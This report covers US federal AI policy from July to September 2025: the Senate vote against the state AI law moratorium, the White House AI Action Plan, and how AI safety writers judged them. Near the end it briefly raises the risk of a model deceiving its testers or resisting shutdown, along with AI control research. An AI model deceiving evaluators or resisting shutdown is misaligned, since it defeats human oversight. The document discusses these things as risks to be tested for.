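# US federal AI policy on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, July to September 2025

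## Where the discussion took place and how frontier AI was overseen in mid-2025

In July 2025 the US government made two decisions relevant to the oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 federal actions.

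Writers on AI safety followed both decisions. Their field deals with serious harm from AI systems, including loss of control, which is the risk that a system acts against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Much of the field's public argument takes place in newsletters and on two websites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

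### The Alignment Forum and LessWrong

LessWrong is the older and larger of the two sites, and its maintainers describe it as a community for better reasoning and decision-making. Anyone may create an account and post, subject to moderation. The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for research on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act according to human values.

The two sites share their code, database and user accounts. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, which dates from 2021, the software automatically copies anything new on the Forum to LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Forum only if a Forum member or administrator promotes it. Most are never promoted, so a post's presence on LessWrong doesn't show that it is also on the Forum.

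At the time of the FAQ, only 50 to 100 members could post directly to the Forum or promote posts to it from LessWrong. Everyone else could write on LessWrong and hope a member promoted their post, or submit it to a review queue and get an answer within three days. Working on alignment professionally did not guarantee membership. In the discussion *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a reply on behalf of the site said that the team does not answer applications individually but consults them when it sends out a round of invitations, and that it accepts very few people.

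That filter largely explains why the Forum holds mostly technical research. Its rule of thumb is that a suitable post presents a thought a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. When the team surveyed 34 early users about what they wanted to read, new theoretical work scored 4.4 out of 5 and new machine-learning work 4.2, while forecasts about advanced AI without a clear link to alignment scored 2.2. None of the survey's eight categories was law or public policy. Policy can still appear when it bears on a researcher's question. The FAQ includes "the strategic landscape" in the Forum's scope, and in November 2026 the front page carried a post on whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

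LessWrong has far more policy discussion than the Alignment Forum. In an April 2025 thread, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the site, estimated that governance and outreach made up roughly 15 percent of all submissions. Habryka also sorted a sample of posts tagged "AI" and found 34 percent clearly relevant to governance, with another 12 percent doubtful. A second participant went through the same titles and got 12 to 15 percent. The results differed because Habryka had counted any post with a bearing on policy, whatever its main subject. Another commenter pointed out that many AI policy writers publish on the newsletter platform Substack and never copy their work to LessWrong.

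Five searches for Alignment Forum posts from July to September 2025 on the Senate vote, the Action Plan or state AI laws found none. This is fairly weak evidence that the Forum did not discuss them, because the searches did not cover its full archive and saved copies of posts can lack the mark that identifies a Forum post. LessWrong's topic page *Regulation and AI Risk* lists seven posts from those three months but does not show which of them, if any, also appeared on the Forum. Only one was about US state legislation. In that post, published on 2 July, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, disputed the claim that more than 1,000 state bills would hobble innovation. It had 6 points from readers' votes, while a lawyer's post on how to define a ban on artificial general intelligence had 253.

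The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt did respond to the Senate vote, in a short note in *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes* on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement. Greenblatt urged people worried about catastrophic risk to consider jobs at the groups that had lobbied against the moratorium, and suspected that the field neglected such work because it had lower status than research.

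### The main writers and outlets

The readings of the two decisions therefore come from too few people and organisations to represent the view of the Forum's researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI and reposts it on LessWrong. His posts are often very long; a 2024 guide to a single California bill has an estimated reading time of 53 minutes. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the conduct of AI companies, and used its records for a LessWrong survey of corporate lobbying, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a newsletter for readers without technical training and also posts it on the EA Forum. *AI Safety Newsletter #60* covered the Action Plan. Transformer is a publication on AI and its politics, edited by the journalist Shakeel Hashim.

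The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research, advises governments and companies, and runs fellowships, and its team grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock published a list of promising recommendations in the Action Plan the day it was released.

### Federal oversight on 1 July 2025

President Biden oversaw frontier AI mainly through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Presidents can revoke executive orders, and President Trump rescinded this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Congress had passed no law that would keep the reporting requirement in force.

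The government kept its AI testing body but changed its name. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to their major new models before and after release. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a further sign that the administration put innovation first. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

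The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI six tasks:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. These tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
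- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour.
- Work with other parts of the government, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, on methods of evaluation and on the evaluations themselves.
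- Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

Despite the change of tone, much of the old institute's work remained. CAISI stayed inside NIST and could still test American models for the dangers that most concerned security officials. However, the list does not include loss of control. It mentions the closest danger, covert and malicious behaviour, only for adversaries' systems, although an American model could also deceive its users. CAISI's staff could perhaps test for loss of control under the second or third task, so the subject seems to have been a low priority rather than forbidden.

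CAISI's larger weakness, which its predecessor shared, was that it had no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. A developer could legally decline to sign an agreement. General laws, such as the ban on deceiving consumers, still applied to AI companies, but no federal statute required a frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks or publish a safety plan. Until California passed SB 53, its transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025, the governance of frontier AI "largely rested on voluntary commitments", according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*.

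In July 2025, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The Center for AI Safety reported that it was the first system OpenAI treated as posing a "high" biological and chemical risk, meaning that it could give non-experts meaningful help in creating known threats. The category comes from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The company set the threshold, decided to treat the system as reaching it, chose the safeguards and released the product. It may have done all of this well, but no federal law required it to do any of it, or to continue if a competitor stopped.

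### Why state bills mattered so much

With no federal statute in place, state legislatures were the most likely source of binding rules, and a law in one large state could affect the whole country. A frontier developer trains a model once and sells access to it nationwide. If California requires the company to publish a safety plan, people in other states can read it too. If the company must change how it tests a model before release, it is unlikely to train a second, less tested version for the other 49 states. Several of the leading developers also have their headquarters in California, and none could easily give up such a large market.

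Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, noted that state legislators believed they had a window to shape AI governance for their own citizens "and for everyone else". The California state senator Josh Becker argued more narrowly, in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), that states need room to act "in the absence of a strong federal standard".

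Opponents of state AI laws could argue from the same facts that if a California law works as a national law, legislators whom most Americans cannot vote for are regulating a national industry, and fifty legislatures might do so in incompatible ways. This is a serious objection, and a federal standard would answer it. It gives less support to a ban on state rules without a federal standard, which would have left the voluntary system as it was.

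Stein-Perlman thought that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a bill on safety duties for frontier developers, were too weak to make much difference, but supported both in deference to experts who were more hopeful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study that follows events to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. It suggested that these state experiments could serve as a blueprint for federal legislation.

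### How Congress could override the states

Under the US Constitution, federal law can preempt, or override, state law. A valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole subject without setting federal rules in their place. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, Congress began to phase out federal control of air fares and also barred the states from regulating them. The AI moratorium would likewise have removed state rules without adding federal ones.

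Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explained that this presumption might lead judges to read an ambiguous ban narrowly, applying it to laws aimed directly at AI but not to general laws that happen to affect AI systems.

An ordinary preemption bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a special procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The 2025 tax and spending package, which its supporters called the One Big Beautiful Bill, passed the Senate through reconciliation by 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House had already passed its version by a single vote, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* noted. The moratorium's sponsors put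 it into this package so they could hope to pass it without any Democratic support.

The Byrd rule limits that shortcut by letting senators strike from a reconciliation bill any provision without a real effect on the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply. In 2021, for example, the parliamentarian advised that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour did not comply, and the Senate passed that year's pandemic relief package without it. A ban on enforcing state AI laws would not by itself raise or spend federal money, so it looked open to the same challenge. The Senate's drafters therefore tied the moratorium to BEAD, a federal programme of broadband grants. In June 2025 the parliamentarian found the provision compliant, as reported in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, so its opponents needed enough votes to remove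 it.

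## The Senate vote of 1 July 2025 and what safety writers took from it

The moratorium went through three main versions in seven weeks. The House passed a ten-year ban that bound every state. The Senate made the ban a condition of receiving broadband money, and two senators then agreed to cut it to five years. The deal collapsed within a day, and the Senate struck the whole provision.

### The House's ten-year ban

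The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) placed the ban in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. For ten years, the ban would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term included any formula based on statistics or data analysis whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision, so a landlord's tenant-screening score could count. States could still have passed AI laws, but the ban would have applied to those as well as to laws already in force.

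The House passed the bill by 215–214 on 22 May, after some changes of wording that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". The House text, as reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, had four exceptions:

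- Laws whose main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or simplifying permits.
- Laws that placed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, performance, documentation or civil liability. A general law could impose such a requirement if it treated AI in the same way as other systems that do a comparable job.
- Fees and bonds, if they were reasonable, based on costs and the same for comparable systems.
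- Any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

The drafters joined the first three exceptions with "and". Read literally, that meant an ordinary consumer protection law had to promote AI as well as treat it equally to be exempt. The Senate's five-year text later made the first two exceptions alternatives.

Neither wording would have exempted a typical frontier safety law. A duty to publish a safety plan is a documentation requirement specific to AI, and states usually enforce such duties with civil fines. Under the House text, a state could have kept the duty only by making violations a crime.

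### The Senate's broadband condition

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, needed to give the ban a budget effect. On 5 June the committee released a version that let the Commerce Department withhold a share of $500 million in new BEAD grants from states that regulated AI, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The parliamentarian ruled in favour of the ban on 21 June, according to CFO Dive. By then the ban's drafters were calling it a "temporary pause", Axios (2025) reported.

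The new money was small beside the $42.45 billion that BEAD already had. Cruz maintained that the ban was a condition on the new money only. Bullock and Arnold (2025) disagreed in *The AI Moratorium*, a LawAI commentary, citing a clause that let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, grants from a state that broke the ban, no matter when it had awarded them. A state that accepted any new money and later enforced a forbidden law, even by mistake, could lose its whole share of the older fund. A state that refused the new money also ran some risk, because if the department took back its existing grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the ban to get the money again.

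Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the danger was greater. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that the text would immediately freeze the older money, because states had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. Utah, for example, had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law to spend the money, even if it never asked for new funds.

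Obsolete reported that the parliamentarian reopened the ruling on 26 June and that the drafters narrowed the clause. The final wording, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), let the department take back grants from states that breached the ban only if they had received some of the new $500 million. Cruz's assurance was therefore correct for states that turned the new money down, though his critics were still right about states that took it.

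This choice mattered a great deal for frontier AI because the states with the main frontier bills depended least on the grants. By Obsolete's figures, New York's BEAD money amounted to 0.3 percent of its state budget, compared with 22 percent in Montana. New York and California could perhaps have refused the new grants and kept enforcing whatever they passed. Cantwell doubted that they would have a free choice, arguing in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick could reject a state's broadband plan unless it included the new money.

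AI companies might also have been able to enforce the ban themselves, because it was a flat prohibition and courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private parties sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that this left the provision vulnerable to a second Byrd rule challenge. The rule allowed the ban only as a necessary condition of a federal grant, and a lawsuit by a company that is not party to the grant is hardly such a condition. As far as they could tell, the parliamentarian had not ruled on the point.

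### The five-year deal and its collapse

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the ban because it threatened state laws protecting children and recording artists. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, protects musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and widened its exceptions.

The new text exempted "generally applicable" laws and gave examples, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The exemption covered only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The new text dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties.

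LawAI warned that the burden test would cause litigation and would fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the moratorium, told Reason that the wider exception made those laws more likely to survive. The text supports LawAI more than Chilson, because a law written specifically against AI voice cloning is not obviously a general law, and it burdens AI on purpose. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made the same point about child safety laws in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cantwell's example, a 1981 Arkansas ban on automated telemarketing calls, might not count as general either, because it treats machines differently from human callers.

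The deal's only benefit for frontier safety laws was an earlier end to the ban. Mowshowitz, writing on LessWrong on 1 July, saw some value in that because a five-year ban was more likely to expire before AI had decided humanity's future. But he thought the text still outlawed every state measure that would help against the gravest risks, which was true only for states that took the money.

According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on Monday, less than 24 hours after making it. Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement printed in full by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed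 its own laws on children's safety and online privacy.

The Senate took up the ban early on Tuesday 1 July. Cruz told colleagues that the deal would have passed easily and that President Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. He then withdrew the five-year text and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's competing amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Her amendment, which Cantwell co-sponsored, read in full "Strike section 40012" and removed both the ban and the $500 million.

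### What the 99–1 vote measured

Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted for the amendment to remove the moratorium, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. A short link post on LessWrong, *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, mistakenly described the result as "99 votes against the amendment" and called it a strong signal. T_W posted the same text on the EA Forum, where nobody commented on it.

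Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium opposed it. Chilson wrote that Republican leaders arranged the vote to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill, after Blackburn's withdrawal had thrown their side into confusion. He said they intended a 100–0 result so that nobody would mistake it for a real count. Chilson called the outcome a very close win for the moratorium's opponents. Mowshowitz had first argued that nobody wanted to be on record as supporting the ban once it was clearly going to fail. He accepted Chilson's account and added it to his post, but still thought that support had begun to crumble before the leaders stepped in.

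Chilson had a reason to play down the defeat, but much of the evidence supports him. Cruz voted against his own proposal, and he said on the floor that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Chilson did get one detail wrong. He thought Cruz had moved Blackburn's amendment, but the Congressional Record shows that Blackburn moved it herself and insisted on the roll call, without which there would have been no 99–1 count.

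Tillis's vote is weak evidence of his views on AI. Mowshowitz reported that Tillis was opposing every amendment on principle, and Tillis had voted no on the six roll calls just before. Five of those votes do little to support Mowshowitz's account, because they were on Democratic proposals that nearly all Republicans rejected. The sixth is better evidence, because it was on a Republican amendment to end wind and solar tax credits, which divided the party.

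If senators had voted their real preferences, the result would probably have been close. Republicans held 53 seats, and a tied vote defeats an amendment, as happened to one on school vouchers earlier that night. Even with every Democrat in favor, striking the ban required four Republican votes. Andrews counted four Republicans who had been vocal opponents from the start, including Blackburn. With her on Cruz's side, the five-year version might have survived. But News From The States expected Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson to vote against the moratorium, and Rand Paul had also objected to it. Those four would have been enough without Blackburn.

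The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that had campaigned against the moratorium, also did not treat the vote as a rejection of preemption itself. It blamed the defeat on how the drafters had shaped the proposal to fit the reconciliation rules. Cruz had by then pledged to bring the idea back.

### Who defeated the moratorium, and why

Mowshowitz was glad of the result but unhappy with the debate. In his view, all the important opposition came from Republicans, including some of Trump's most committed supporters. They spoke about the power of large technology companies, children, privacy, copyright and bias against conservatives. Hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk, and the only exception he named was the podcaster Joe Rogan. He presumed that such fears had influenced people who did not voice them, but gave no evidence for this. He complained that neither side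 had offered a long-term plan for governing advanced AI.

Blackburn's account fits this reading. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) listed the harms that concerned her as copyright infringement, copied voices and likenesses, and AI-generated sexual abuse material. She praised a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people. She did not mention loss of control, or AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks.

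Another exception in Congress was Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, who refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Her main complaint, though, was that the ban took power away from the states.

Mowshowitz was right that the undecided votes were Republican, which is why Republican concerns decided the matter. But his emphasis on Republicans takes for granted the Democrats, who supplied 47 of the 51 votes needed. Some Democrats had objected early. Jeff Merkley of Oregon attacked the ban on the Senate floor on 3 June in his speech *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) described a rare alliance between Democrats and hardline Republicans. Outside Congress, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general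 opposed the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Organisations concerned with AI safety took part, mostly using other people's arguments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, lobbied against the moratorium. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, used LawAI's analysis of the deobligation clause to warn readers that states could lose their broadband funding. PBS reported that AI safety advocates called the moratorium a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability. This is some evidence for Mowshowitz's guess about unspoken fears among the campaigners, but not among the senators.

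### Whether Congress could afford to wait

Supporters of the moratorium feared that states would pass premature or badly designed laws. Mowshowitz replied that Congress did not have to prevent such laws in advance. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws they had already passed, so its sponsors plainly believed that Congress could override existing state laws. In his view, Congress could therefore wait until a state law caused trouble before overriding it, or override a whole class of laws once it had a federal replacement ready. Blackburn took a similar position in her July article, arguing that states should experiment and that Congress should choose the best of their approaches if it needs a national standard.

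A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that any significant state regulation of AI becomes national in practice because of how the internet works. The commenter expected states to require age checks for AI, as some do for pornography, and then to go further. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) reports the same complaint from critics of California. Another reader replied that Congress could pass its own law, and that it made no sense to stop the states from regulating AI when Congress did not want to do it.

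The objection does weaken the case for waiting. If one state's mistake affects the whole country at once, delay is harmful, and Congress may be slow to correct the mistake. For example, California passed a data privacy law in 2018, and Congress had still not passed a national one seven years later. An ordinary bill to override a state AI law also could not use the moratorium's shortcut through reconciliation. Blackburn told the Senate that it had proved it "cannot legislate on emerging technology". If she was right, the Senate might also fail to fix a bad state law.

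But the same difficulty applies to the ban. If a ten-year moratorium turned out to be a mistake, Congress would have to act to lift it, and until then no state could respond to a new danger. The ban was also far too broad for the problem the commenter described. It covered rules that might change how a company builds its models, but also laws with mainly local effects, such as city bans on rent-setting software. The final Senate version might not have solved that problem at all, because California could have declined the new money and kept setting rules with national effect.

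### What the episode taught about persuasion

Mowshowitz also argued that people who want laws against catastrophic risk can defeat a bad bill by honestly raising every objection to it, including ones that are not their main concern. The coalition against it can be loose, and in this case it needed only a few Republicans. But they have to say what a good bill is really for if they want to pass it, he said, citing Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had recently made that case on LessWrong. They could still offer additional reasons to people with other priorities.

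One commenter thought the natural lesson of the episode was the opposite: add things that other people want, build a huge coalition, and use whatever arguments work politically, even disingenuous ones. After all, worries about child safety and copyright had just achieved something that worries about catastrophe had not.

A broad coalition did win, as the commenter said, but there is little sign that it won through dishonesty. Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years, and LawAI's warning about the broadband money rested on a careful reading of the bill. Mowshowitz's distinction also has a practical basis, because a bill's supporters have to agree on its text and its opponents only have to agree to reject it. Cruz tried something close to the commenter's strategy when he added exceptions to win over Blackburn. He kept her support for less than a day, because the wording of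 the exceptions gave critics something new to attack. Still, nobody in this fight was trying to pass a safety law, so it is weak evidence about how to pass one.

The link post drew a narrower conclusion. Its author thought the five-year version could have passed by a small margin, and that there was a "non-negligible chance" that concern about present-day harms, such as threats to privacy, had decided the outcome. Blackburn's stated reasons make this quite plausible. It also means the alliance was fragile for people worried about catastrophe, because better drafting could have met Blackburn's objections in full and still stopped a state from enforcing a frontier safety law.

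## The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 and how safety writers judged it

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published the AI Action Plan that President Trump had ordered in January. Most of its 30 headings are about building and using AI faster, through quicker permits for data centres, a larger power grid and more AI in the armed forces. The Center for AI Safety listed eight of them as especially relevant to safety.

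The plan has no legal force. Dean Ball, the White House adviser who led the drafting, pointed out that it contained no "shalls" when Statecraft interviewed him shortly after he left government (*How to Write the AI Action Plan*). He wanted each recommendation to be something an agency could do under its existing powers and budget. On 23 July Trump also signed three executive orders, which do bind federal agencies. They dealt with ideological bias in AI that the government buys, permits for data centres, and AI exports, and none covered safety research or testing.

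### What the plan recommended for frontier AI

The plan's safety provisions assign work to federal agencies and require nothing of AI developers, though the agencies may invite companies to take part (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability research aims to explain why a model produces a given output, and robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Alignment researchers use "control" for methods that prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, but the plan does not define the word. The plan gives no budget for the research and justifies it mainly on military grounds, because an unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake.

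The section on evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how reliably) was mostly about the government's own use of AI. NIST and CAISI were to write guidelines for agencies that test the systems they use, and CAISI was to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Regulators were also to explore, "over time", using evaluations when they apply existing law. This was the closest the plan came to a testing requirement for companies, and it left the decision to each regulator.

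CAISI was to test frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". This largely repeated the tasks Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given it in June, but added nuclear weapons to the list of dangers. CAISI still could not demand access to a model. The drafters reasoned that because American models were ahead, dangers found in them would show what foreign adversaries were likely to have soon. The plan also urged the agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

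To prepare for emergencies, NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams would have standards and equipment for AI failures. The federal cybersecurity agency was to revise its playbooks so that officials handling an incident would consult CAISI, among others. The plan did not require companies to report incidents caused by their models.

The plan also recommended stricter enforcement of the rules that keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department and White House offices were to "explore" features that verify a chip's location. A chip might, for example, answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Chipmakers would probably need to build these features in, but the plan did not require them to. Senator Tom Cotton was already citing the passage in support of his Chip Security Act, according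 to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, while a House committee was considering replacing the bill's continuous location checks with periodic ones.

The plan's strictest wording concerned synthetic DNA. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to use suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan called for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Someone who used an AI model to help design a pathogen would still need the DNA, so screening helps no matter which model they used.

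The plan set one condition for frontier developers. To sell language models to the government, they would have to keep the models "free from top-down ideological bias", a requirement unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### The clause on state laws

The plan did not revive the moratorium, but it recommended that agencies awarding AI-related funds work with the White House budget office to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make an award less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its duties. The plan said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it gave no criteria for distinguishing prudent laws from burdensome ones.

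In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, LawAI's Bullock (2025) welcomed this as a retreat from the moratorium but doubted that either tool was strong. He found hardly any significant AI-related federal funding that went to states, so the government would have to offer new money before it could threaten to withhold it. The FCC's power seemed to come from section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. Bullock doubted that this power could support a broad challenge to state AI laws. The FCC would probably have to propose a rule, take public comments and defend the rule in court against the states.

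Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took the funding threat more seriously. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of staff comments on the plan, he argued that the threat's force would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related", and he expected the sums at stake to grow as the administration pushed AI into more of government. The plan gives this view some support, because it told the Labor and Education Departments to make AI skills a core objective of relevant education and job-training funds, which could turn ordinary grants to states into AI-related ones. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws also again targeted the BEAD broadband money.

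Even so, the plan let agencies withhold money only if a state's rules might hinder the purpose of that particular award. A law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan, for example, seems unlikely to hinder a grant for training electricians. Bullock was probably right about the funding condition as the plan described it, and Chilukuri was probably right about how a determined administration might use it.

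Mowshowitz was also unsure how far officials would go. He would have been content if they targeted state laws on algorithmic discrimination and left New York's RAISE Act alone. But at the launch event Trump had called for "a single federal standard", and Mowshowitz suspected that it might contain no rules.

### Why the plan pleased safety writers

Safety writers had expected a much worse plan. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, had thought it would not even acknowledge the risks of AI. Representatives of three advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute, told him they liked at least parts of it. The Center for AI Safety picked out eight of the plan's policies and called them "a great step in the right direction", and much better than the administration's earlier rhetoric had suggested.

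Mowshowitz gave the most detailed favourable reading in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, published in his newsletter and on LessWrong. He went through the recommendations one by one and found most of them helpful but too weak. He was pleasantly surprised that the plan included interpretability, and he praised its DNA screening because he considered biological attack the biggest practical near-term danger. He asked how the government would make sure CAISI's tests happened before a model's release, and what it would do if CAISI found something.

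He also had a reason to think the good provisions might last in an administration that was not worried about catastrophe. Nobody can deploy a system they cannot rely on, so work on alignment and evaluations is useful even to someone who only wants to beat China. The plan's military case for interpretability rests on the same idea. The argument is convincing for everyday reliability but weaker for dangers that appear only in much more capable systems, because a model can be useful enough to sell long before anyone knows whether its successors will stay under control.

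The plan's admirers also had serious reservations. Mowshowitz noted that it never mentioned loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He believed the people who wrote it were trying to prepare for AGI but were not free to say so. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the omission of loss of control was a "missed opportunity". The introduction does include a promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could cover loss of control. But an agency instructed to test for cyberattacks and weapons might never check whether a model deceives its testers or resists being shut down.

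Transformer added that better evaluations would help only if companies ran them, which no federal rule required. Nobody knew how much money would go to interpretability and robustness either, so little of the promised research might happen.

The Center for AI Safety was uneasy about two policies that Mowshowitz had treated more lightly. The first was the plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Center thought encouraging the release of dangerous models would be a mistake, but found that the specific measures mostly gave computing resources to academics, who were unlikely to build frontier systems. The second was the drive to export American AI to allies, which could give malicious actors dangerous capabilities if the buyers had poor security.

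### What safety groups had asked for

The White House invited public comments before writing the plan and received more than 10,000. CAIS AF, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, sent recommendations aimed at keeping AI chips from hostile groups, deterring rivals from dangerous projects and keeping the US competitive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based its proposals on the view that AI could cause human extinction, but its summary, *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, argued that they would be worthwhile even for readers who did not share that view.

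| Request | Who asked | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory location checks on advanced chips | CAIS AF | A recommendation to explore such checks |
| Stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers | CAIS AF | Nothing |
| More intelligence on foreign frontier AI | CAIS AF | A recommendation to collect and share it |
| Easier immigration for AI talent | CAIS AF | Nothing |
| More government capacity | MIRI | Recruitment of AI researchers and more work on evaluations |
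| Coordination with China on AI governance | MIRI | Nothing, but measures against Chinese influence in international bodies |
| Limits on dangerous proliferation | MIRI | Tighter chip controls, but also support for open-weight models and exports |

The groups had the most success when they wanted the government to learn more or be tougher on foreign rivals. They won no duties on American developers and no talks with China. This was a far greater loss for MIRI than for CAIS AF, because an American lead does not help if the leading system escapes control.

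### The language of a race

The White House's official web page for *America's AI Action Plan* begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan's introduction adds that AI's benefits are "ours to seize, or to lose". The Center for AI Safety found this misleading. It argued that electricity and the internet had helped people far beyond the countries that developed them, and that Americans could likewise benefit from AI without dominating it. The Center thought the real contest was over the balance of power with China, and that racing for dominance would create its own dangers.

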